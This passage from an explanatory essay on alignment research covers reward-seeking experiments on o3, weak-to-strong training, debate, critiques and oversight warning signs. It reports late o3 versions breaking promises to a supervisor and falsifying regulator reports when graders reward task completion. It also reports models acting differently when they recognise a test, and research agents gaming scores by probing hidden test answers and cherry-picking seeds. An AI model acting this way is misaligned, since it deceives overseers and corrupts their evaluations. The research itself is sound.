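Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and users prefer double ones. In the other's, the preferences are the other way round. Either kind of quotation mark works equally well, so neither choice is better code. The researchers then gave both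 copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated:

gap = rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them − rate of single quotes when users prefer them

If the first copy uses single quotes 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap.

The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader's preference and someone else's. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models tended to assume that everyone else shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, adopted a coding style that the documents attributed to European Union law, reasoning that the leadership must want to comply with the law.

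To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified whom the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models were trained to please. It also did so for the user-pleasing model on short programming problems, but on the other three sets of tasks that model still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to an existing lean towards the grader that training had to overcome. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that a small gap in the grader's favour is weak evidence that a model is trying to please the grader.

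They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gaps changed comparatively little. If later versions had just been better at absorbing documents, we would expect those gaps to grow too. The rise was clear on some sets of tasks, but results were mixed on others.

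In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then couldn't finish its task without breaking the promise. The documents now set honesty against finishing the task. These are the shares of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

| What the grader rewards, according to the documents | What OpenAI's leadership wants | Early version | Late version |
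|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | Honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | Finishing the task | 24% | 9% |

Over training, broken promises fell from 24% to 9% in the second situation, where the model believes that honesty earns reward, but more than doubled in the first. A designer who had tested only the second situation would reasonably have concluded that training was making the model more honest. Another test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar pattern, with a small gap between the two situations for the early version and a large one for the late version.

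The differences between the percentages are more informative than the percentages themselves. Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than usual, perhaps because the documents mentioned promises so often. The tested versions were also unfinished models without safety training, so we can't tell from the results how often the released o3 behaved like this.

Reinforcement learning may not always produce reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The effect did not appear. This was a small project for a training course, and Olmo's training may have been too different from o3's for a fair comparison.

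### Why varied training might make this worse

Designers often respond to a model's bad habit by training it on a wider variety of tasks, so that the habit no longer increases reward. This may work badly against reward-seeking, because working out what the grader will reward is useful in almost every task.

Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 1% of attempts and otherwise relies on a habit that works only on the current task, and both approaches earn full reward. If it makes 10,000 attempts at one task, training reinforces the habit 9,900 times and the reasoning 100 times. If it makes those attempts across 500 tasks, 20 at each, training reinforces each task's habit only about 20 times but still reinforces the reasoning 100 times, because the same reasoning works on every task.

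*Physics of RL* develops this idea in a simplified mathematical model, where enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training even if it starts out very rare. On a log-log plot, the variety needed rises in roughly a straight line as the starting rate falls. My example has the same property, because a strategy that starts ten times rarer needs about ten times as many tasks to be reinforced more than each habit.

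*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Honestly trying to do what the designers want also works across many environments, as long as those environments reward it correctly, so variety should favour both strategies over narrow habits. Which of the two prevails probably depends on which is more common at the start and on how often the grader makes mistakes that a reward-seeking model can anticipate.

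### Mistakes that reviewers miss

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this worry to AI agents that do safety research. The paper assumes that the agents aren't secretly trying to sabotage the work. It argues that people could still end up with a convincing case that a dangerous model is safe, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

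To see how this works, suppose that reviewers catch 90% of obvious mistakes and 10% of subtle ones in a batch of research reports:

| | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Mistakes caught | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 10 | 46 | 14 |
| After training that removes obvious mistakes | 5 | 10 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| After training that also doubles subtle mistakes | 5 | 20 | 6.5 | 18.5 |

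In the second row, reviewers miss a larger share of the remaining mistakes (63%, up from 23%) but fewer mistakes in total, so concentrating mistakes where reviewers don't look is not harmful in itself. The harm in the third row comes from training that also rewarded new subtle mistakes because they make the work look better. Reviewers could hardly tell the two outcomes apart, since they would catch 5.5 mistakes in one case and 6.5 in the other.

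The experiment on hurried judges is evidence that the outcome in the third row can happen, at least when the judges are weak. Bowkis and colleagues present an argument rather than an experiment, so they can't say how common that outcome is. They add that an AI's mistakes may not look like the human mistakes reviewers have learned to spot, and that reviewers may have to hurry because agents produce so much work.

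They also describe a problem that could remain even if every individual report were sound. Suppose ten studies each find no sign that a model is dangerous, and a dangerous model would have a 50% chance of passing each one. If the studies are independent, a dangerous model would pass all ten about once in 1,000 times. Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work. The assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and if it is false, a dangerous model would pass every study. The chance of passing all ten is then about 10%, so the evidence is roughly 100 times weaker than it looked. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share such assumptions.

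Science usually recovers from mistakes like these. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's work led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't count on this, because researchers might discover their mistake by releasing a dangerous model. This is a strong reason for caution about very capable systems. It applies less to ordinary products, where developers can often withdraw a bad update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

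### Does honesty carry over from easy cases to hard ones?

These problems would matter less if designers could train a model on questions that overseers can judge reliably, and then trust it on questions they can't. A child who learns not to lie about broken plates may grow up to be an accountant who doesn't lie about taxes, even if the parents know nothing about accounting.

Easy questions don't reveal which rule the model has learned. If overseers are always right about the training questions, "give the true answer" and "give the answer that overseers will accept" earn the same reward. The two rules differ only on hard questions, which the designers left out. Including the hard questions can make matters worse. If overseers are wrong about 5% of the training questions and a model can predict their mistakes, the second rule earns full reward and the first earns only 95%.

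Some encouraging evidence suggests that good behaviour learned in training extends beyond it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic situations. Its behaviour improved even in subjects outside the training, and the improvement persisted despite attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, obtained the same main results with an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but much weaker ones with other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

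These studies tested whether good behaviour spreads from one subject to another, not whether it spreads to questions that overseers can't judge. A model that has learned to please its graders would also do well on a new subject if it could guess what they wanted there. The late version of o3 broke few promises when it believed graders rewarded honesty and many when it believed they didn't, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

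Bowkis and colleagues also warn against being reassured by models' success at tasks without a clear right answer, such as writing. People can tell good writing from bad fairly well, so training has had a reliable signal. That success doesn't show that a model will be good at judging, for example, whether an experiment really measures honesty, a question experts themselves may get systematically wrong.

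I think the hopeful view is plausible but needs testing. One test is to choose questions that specialists can answer but ordinary labellers can't, train the model using only the labellers' judgments on easier questions, and have the specialists mark its answers to the hard ones. Another is to use research problems that somebody solved after the model's training data ends. Bowkis and colleagues suggest both kinds of task for studying oversight, because researchers already know the answers. A good result would still leave some doubt about questions too hard for the specialists.

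### Warning signs

The most direct warning is approval rising while accuracy stays flat on questions whose answers the designers know but kept out of training. The designers can then use the formula from the experiment on hurried judges to estimate how much of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. They need many questions, because with 250 questions and accuracy near 50%, chance can move the measured accuracy by about six points in either direction, which could hide a real improvement or decline.

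Labellers' approval can rise while accuracy stays flat without the model misleading anyone, because its answers may have become shorter or clearer. That is a real improvement if it is what the designers wanted. Rising accuracy doesn't rule out misleading answers, because it is measured on questions with known answers, which tend to be easier to check than the rest of the work. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that noticed a conflict between users and graders, decided it was a test, and sided with the users for that reason.

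Designers should also watch how often judges accept outputs known to be wrong. If this rate rises, the judges are getting worse at catching the model's mistakes, and their approval is becoming less useful as a training signal. But the rate can also rise because the model has stopped making obvious mistakes, as in the second row of the table of research reports. It therefore helps to count accepted wrong outputs per 100 outputs of any kind. If that number falls, people who rely on the judges' approval will meet fewer mistakes, even though the judges are missing a larger share of them. If both numbers rise, designers should stop training on those judgments.

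The judges may also change, by getting tired or learning to trust the model. Designers can check for this by mixing outputs from an old version of the model into every batch without labelling them. If the judges accept more of the old version's mistakes than they used to, the judges have changed, not just the outputs.

Designers can have specialists and ordinary labellers compare the same pairs of outputs throughout training. Suppose the two groups agree on 80% of pairs at first and 65% later. The outputs may have acquired a fault that only specialists can see, or a style that only specialists dislike. Both groups may also be guessing more because the outputs in each pair have become nearly equal in quality. If agreement within each group hasn't fallen, guessing is unlikely to explain the drop, and the designers should independently check the facts in some of the disputed pairs.

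This comparison works only if the specialists see something that ordinary labellers miss and somebody acts on the result. OpenAI's expert testers had said that GPT-4o felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave their remarks less weight than the good results from users.

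## Training a model with overseers who know less

When overseers can't judge a task reliably, designers can still train on the flawed labels and hope that the model outperforms the people who supplied them, or they can help the overseers judge better. Researchers have tried both, usually with a small model standing in for the overseer. They use questions with known answers so they can measure how much worse the model performs because of the weak supervision.

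### Weak-to-strong training

Weak-to-strong training means training a more capable model on labels from a less capable supervisor. Burns and colleagues set out the standard experiment in 2023:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the teacher, on correct labels, and have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well the student could have done.

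They measured the result by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (fully supervised copy − teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the fully supervised copy 90% and the student 75%. The PGR is then (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. It would be 0 if the student matched its teacher, 1 if it matched the fully supervised copy, and negative if it did worse than its teacher.

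On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2. Students recovered much less when predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer, which is worrying because reward models in RLHF are trained to make this prediction.

PGR can make weak labels look more useful than they are. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), the teacher answered 43.1% of general-knowledge questions correctly, and the student answered 73.8% correctly before any training. Training on a random selection of the teacher's labels raised the student to 74.7%, and training on correct labels raised it to 81.2%. The PGR, which is measured from the teacher's score, is 0.83, although the teacher's labels added less than one point. *Trust Functions* therefore measures improvement from the untrained student's score, which gives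 0.12.

### Why a student may not copy its teacher's mistakes

A model that trains for long enough on predictable mistakes will learn them, as with the pale wolves described earlier. Burns and colleagues hoped that a strong student would learn the intended task first. A model that can write complicated code probably already has some idea of whether a program does what the user asked. The teacher's labels then only have to show the student that, of the many things it can already recognise, this is the one the designers care about.

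A student can also learn to use features that its teacher can't recognise. Suppose the task is to tell dogs from cats, and out of every 100 photographs, 45 show only a face, 45 show a face and a tail, and 10 show only a tail. The teacher recognises faces but not tails, so it labels the 90 photographs with faces correctly and guesses on the other 10, getting about 5 right. About 50 of the 55 photographs that show a tail therefore have the right label. A student that can recognise tails will learn which ones belong to dogs, and can then label the photographs its teacher had to guess on.

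Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, prove a result of this kind for simple image networks. When data is plentiful, the student corrects its teacher's labels early in training. In their experiments, the student lost this advantage when it was trained until it fitted every label, and ended up with an error rate close to the teacher's. A designer who has only the teacher's labels would see agreement with them rise throughout training and might not know when to stop.

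Theorists have found other reasons why a student might outperform its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (September 2026) shows that a student with a limited number of labelled examples may be unable to reproduce its teacher exactly. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds that, in idealised networks, the student's error can scale with the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error would quarter the student's. It also identifies conditions in which the student doesn't improve on its teacher.

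Burns and colleagues got better results with a "confidence loss", which trains the student towards a mixture of the teacher's label and the student's own current answer, usually half of each. If the teacher gives a statement a 20% chance of being true but the student classifies it as true, the student's target becomes 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, so training no longer pushes it towards "false". With this loss, GPT-4 typically recovered nearly 80% of the gap on the language tasks.

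The same confidence loss does harm when the student is confidently wrong. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on labels from GPT-2. Adding the confidence loss raised PGR from 0.46 to 0.61 on science questions, but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.11 on yes-or-no questions about short passages.

### Unfamiliar data

Labellers often have to work on material that is unfamiliar as well as difficult. A radiologist may misread scans from a different machine, for example. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with a teacher that had learned from ordinary photographs and then labelled distorted ones. On ordinary photographs, the teacher scored 54.9%, the student 66.8% and the fully supervised copy 74.5%, a PGR of about 0.61. For 11 of the 19 kinds of distortion,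 however, the student did worse than its teacher.

Their remedy uses several teachers. The student first trains on examples that all the teachers label the same way. It then trains on all the examples, while the algorithm adjusts how much weight each teacher's labels get. In most cases the best teacher's labels ended up with the most weight, even though the algorithm had no correct labels to compare them with.

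The improvement was small. On three sets of images from new places or times, average PGR was 0.02 with one teacher, 0.10 with three equally weighted teachers and 0.16 with the new method. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the teacher scored 43.8% and the student 52.8%. Training on correct labels would have raised the student's score to 94.8%. In the main experiments the teachers differed only in their random starting points, and Jeon and colleagues doubt that this captures how much human experts differ.

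### When to trust a weak teacher

Designers can also leave out the labels that are probably wrong. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether each answer was right, then kept only the answers it rated most likely to be right. Training on these raised the student's score from 73.8% to 80.9%, almost as high as with correct labels. The same student had gained less than a point from unfiltered labels.

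The filter needs some correct labels to learn from. These can come from a different dataset, but the questions should have the same format, because a filter trained on multiple-choice questions worked less well on chess puzzles. The filter can't be applied directly to people, since nobody can read a labeller's internal activity in this way. Designers could instead have specialists check a sample of each labeller's work to learn which kinds of item to leave out.

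In the chess experiments, the filter mostly kept easier puzzles. This did no harm, and some students performed better than with correct labels. But in other work, leaving out the doubtful labels could remove the very cases for which the designers wanted a better model.

Lang, Huang and Li train the student, rather than the teacher, to estimate whether it can answer a question correctly, using other datasets with known answers. When the student is confident, it trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the teacher's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as the teacher, PGR rose from 0.46 to 0.65 on science questions and from 0.04 to 0.15 on the yes-or-no questions.

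This method gives overseers less influence where the student is most confident. That is sensible if the student is usually right when it is confident. But if it has learned a common misconception, training will strengthen it, and a labeller who knows better will have no chance to correct it.

### Nine AI agents work on the problem

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic used weak-to-strong training to test whether AI agents can do safety research. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, a kind of task on which weak-to-strong training had worked poorly in 2023.

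In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace and a vague suggestion of where to start, and they shared code and findings on a forum. After five days and 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000, they reached 0.97. Agents without suggested starting points soon settled on similar ideas, but still scored almost three times as high as the researchers.

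One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of item and combines its label with the student's own opinion. Suppose the teacher prefers reply A and is right 70% of the time on such items, while the student is 90% sure that B is better. By Bayes's rule, the chance that B is better is:

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.79

The student therefore trains on a label that favours B, even though its teacher chose A.

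Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems that Anthropic uses to train its products. The best version gained 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. They found that the model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. If the student in the example were only 52% sure of B, the formula would give 0.32, and the teacher's choice of A would stand. The researchers had asked the model to choose A or B in a single token, without reasoning first, and suspect that letting it reason might work better.

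They also applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, adjusting only the settings. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code, where the best human-tuned method reached about half that. Another method reached 0.75 in mathematics but worsened the results for code.

The agents also found several ways to score well without solving the problem:

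- In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher.
- In coding, agents grouped the programs by which model had probably written them, and worked out which groups were more often correct.
- Agents ran the programs on tests of their own, so they needed neither the teacher nor the student to judge them.
- Agents trained many copies of a student from different random starting points, picked the one that happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation.
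- Agents changed their prediction for one test question at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the hidden answer.

The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected.

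The 0.97 probably overstates the agents' success, because they could submit predictions to the same test as often as they liked. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence, since the agents had developed the methods on a different task. Comparing 800 hours of agents' work with two people's seven days is also not quite fair, although the agents' results would still look impressive if the researchers had spent several times as long.

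The agents had a score calculated from the correct answers. A designer with weak overseers lacks such a score, and so can't run the same search on the real task. The designer can borrow a method that agents found elsewhere, but the trial on Sonnet 4 suggests that borrowed methods may not work.

### Do small models make the same mistakes as people?

The most important objection to these experiments, which Burns and colleagues raise themselves, is that a small model's mistakes may not resemble a person's. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it may easily predict the mistakes a person would make. Its training gives it much less reason to learn GPT-2's mistakes. Students may therefore copy human mistakes more readily than they copied those of small models.

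They also point out that GPT-4 had learned from text in which people do the test tasks well, so the weak labels may only have brought out an ability that the student had often seen in its training data. If a future model knows something that no person has ever written down, weak labels may be less able to bring it out.

They reply that the experiment removes one major difference between earlier studies and the real problem, and that researchers can remove others. For example, they suggest using eight- or nine-year-old children as supervisors. They add that weak-to-strong methods would already be useful for training today's models more cheaply. Jeon and colleagues' experiments are closer to the real problem, because human labellers also face unfamiliar material.

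These replies justify doing the research, but they don't justify assuming that its results apply to people. Both differences suggest that a human teacher would produce a lower PGR. The best way to find out is to collect labels from non-specialists on questions that specialists have already answered, train a strong model on those labels, and see whether it repeats the labellers' most common mistakes.

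### Is checking easier than producing?

The other way to keep training is to strengthen the overseer. Most methods for doing this assume that checking work is easier than producing it. Producing work often requires searching through many possibilities, while a checker only has to look at the result. For example, finding the prime factors of 8,051 by trying one prime after another takes 23 divisions, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication.

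This advantage disappears when the checker has to search too. Suppose a programmer writes a login system in a week. A reviewer can prove it insecure by finding one security hole, but can approve it only after ruling out every hole, which could take much longer than a week. Checking is also difficult when the evidence isn't in the output, as with the copied picture described earlier.

Mathematical proofs are a favourable case because all of the reasoning is written down. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two leading models and four smaller ones could check proofs that language models had written for Olympiad-level problems and human experts had already graded. It scored each checker by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs the checker accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected.

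The checkers' scores ranged from 76.6% for a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were also up to 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof three times. They rejected correct proofs about as often as the leading models did, but were 13.3 percentage points more likely to accept a flawed one, which is the more dangerous mistake if the verdicts are used as rewards.

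The smaller checkers typically erred either by restating a faulty step and agreeing with it, or by filling a gap in the proof with their own argument and then giving the proof credit for it.

Better prompts closed much of the gap. Naik and colleagues used a coding agent to search for prompts that make a checker look for particular kinds of error. One prompt asks the checker to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs repairs, which makes use of the checker's habit of filling gaps in proofs. With a set of 12 prompts, one of the smaller models found nearly all of the errors in 140 flawed proofs. But some of these prompts also made the checker reject more than a third of correct proofs.

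For the final version, the researchers ran a general prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and accepted a proof if at least eight of the 12 verdicts were favourable. On one dataset, this raised the smaller Qwen model's score from 75.5% to 85.2%, level with the leading models. The result supports the idea that a weaker checker can judge work well if somebody tells it what to look for. However, the researchers needed hundreds of proofs that experts had already graded to find the prompts and the voting rule.

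### Testing whether help works

To test any kind of help for overseers, designers can use questions that specialists can answer but the overseers can't. Ajeya Cotra proposed this in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the overseers' and the specialists'. The overseers work on the questions with the model's help, and the specialists only mark the results afterward.

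Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in 2022. Participants who answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant did better than both the assistant alone and people without an assistant.

Designers should compare the judges' accuracy with help to both their accuracy alone and the model's accuracy. Suppose judges are right 55% of the time alone and 70% of the time with help, and the model is also right 70% of the time. The judges may have accepted everything the model told them. Designers can check this by looking at the questions the model got wrong. If the judges are right about 40% of those, they are correcting some of its mistakes. If they are right about almost none, designers could use the model's own answers instead and lose almost no accuracy.

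### Critiques and debate

The simplest help to give an overseer is a critique, in which another model points out possible flaws in the output. The overseer then decides whether the flaws are real. Critiques helped people find more flaws in the summaries described in the opening section, and later work found the same for computer programs. But critic models also report flaws that don't exist, so the overseer still has to check their critiques.

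In a debate, two models argue in front of a judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping it would bring out strong arguments for the truth. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where a single model argues for its own answer. In earlier experiments, debate helped most when the judge couldn't see the passage that contained the answer, so some of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting the passage rather than from better judgment.

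*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate with judges that could see the whole task. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its answer. A critic, free to agree or disagree, argued its own view, and a weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles.

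They scored the judges with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

They calculated it once for finding correct answers and once for finding wrong ones, and averaged the two. A judge that approved everything would therefore get a low score, even if most of the answers were correct. These were the results for the five pairs of models:

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge worked through the answer itself in consultancy | In debate |
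|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the instructions | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns cover only the judges' correct verdicts. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, judges often stopped checking the answer once a critic was present and summarised the critic's opinion instead. Their critics were also no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the judges had little to gain from listening to them.

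Where debate helped, it did so mainly by making judges less likely to approve wrong answers, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. Elasky and colleagues also tried giving judges of programs a second consultant instead of a critic, but this did not produce the same benefit. An independent attempt to find fault with an answer is apparently more useful than extra argument in its favour.

The debate added almost nothing after the critic's opening statement. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A designer could therefore generate one critique per answer and skip the rest of the debate.

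All five critics were better at judging answers than at solving the problems, so this advantage doesn't explain when debate helps. That depended on whether the critic was better than the judge. Five pairs are too few to be sure of this rule, or to tell whether a good critic would help a judge that doesn't check. The experiment also didn't train any model on the judges' verdicts, so we don't know whether a proposer would learn to produce answers that fool both the judge and the critic.

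The judges were models, and people may react differently to a critic. Someone with three minutes to judge an answer, like the freelancers in the previous section, would be tempted to accept the critic's opinion without checking it. Designers can test for this by occasionally including a critique they know is wrong and counting how often overseers accept it.

### Feedback from a weaker critic

A weaker critic may also be useful if it gives its feedback to the stronger model instead of a judge. A person who can't solve a problem may still notice that an answer ignores one of the conditions. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had a strong model answer a question, a weaker model criticise the answer and the strong model revise it:

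| Task | Weaker critic | Strong model alone | After feedback and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | Phi-4-mini | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Following detailed instructions | Phi-4-mini | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The mathematics test had only 60 problems, so that improvement means two more correct answers. Any improvement is interesting because the critic could solve only 40% of those problems itself.

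Some of the gain may come from the second attempt rather than the critique. With 16 attempts at each instruction-following task, the strong model succeeded at least once on 77.8% of tasks alone and on 90.8% with feedback. The researchers then reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any, and the model still succeeded on 88.0%. On science tasks, reusing such critiques returned the model's success rate to about what it had been without feedback. A fairer comparison would have let the strong model revise its answer without a critique.

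Jin and colleagues also used the feedback for training. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. They then trained the strong model to answer as if it had seen the critique, without showing it the critique. Its average score rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on following instructions. On science, its average rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

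To select the critiques, the researchers had to know which revised answers were correct. A weak critic can therefore contribute to training, but designers still have to recognise a good answer. The method would suit a project that can check final results but has too few experts to explain what went wrong in each attempt.

### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on what the overseers can't do:

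| What overseers can't do | What to try | What this still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task | Have them compare outputs, or check results automatically | Overseers who catch planted errors, or a reliable test |
| Recognise a bad result in the time they have | Give them more time, or one independent critique | A critic who finds errors that they miss, and time to check its claims |
| Recognise a bad result at all, although specialists can | Pay specialists to label a smaller sample, and use it to filter the other labels | A sample that resembles the rest of the work |
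| Label reliably, although the model probably knows the answers | Weak-to-strong training | Known answers to similar questions, to measure the result |
| Foresee how a model could exploit a scoring rule | Have capable models search for exploits before training | People who recognise an exploit when they see one |
| Notice that training has gone wrong | Mix questions with known answers into every batch | Somebody with the authority to stop |

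Designers should usually start by giving overseers more time and using better-qualified overseers. Both are expensive, but their effects are easier to understand than those of weak-to-strong training. A critique is a reasonable next step if a test on questions with known answers shows that the critic is better than the overseers. Weak-to-strong training makes most sense when the labels are mostly right, the student already has the relevant knowledge, and the new data resembles the data the designers tested the method on.

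All of these remedies need some correct answers from another source, if only to test whether they work. If designers can't get any from specialists, experiments or later events, they can't tell whether a model understands the task better than its overseers or has learned to fool them. In that case, they should leave the task out of training. They should also leave it out if overseers still approve more and more wrong outputs after getting help, or if a mistake could do serious harm before anyone discovers it.

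Leaving a task out of training doesn't stop the model from attempting it, because it may have learned enough elsewhere to produce a convincing answer. Designers may therefore also have to limit how people use the model. Often, though, they can still train it on part of the task. Suppose a company wants to train a model to give tax advice, and its ordinary accountants catch 60% of planted errors alone and 85% with a critic's help. The company could reasonably train on their judgments of common questions while specialists keep checking a sample. If the specialists disagree about a new kind of cross-border arrangement and no court will rule on it for five years, the company should leave those examples out and train the model to refer the client to a person.
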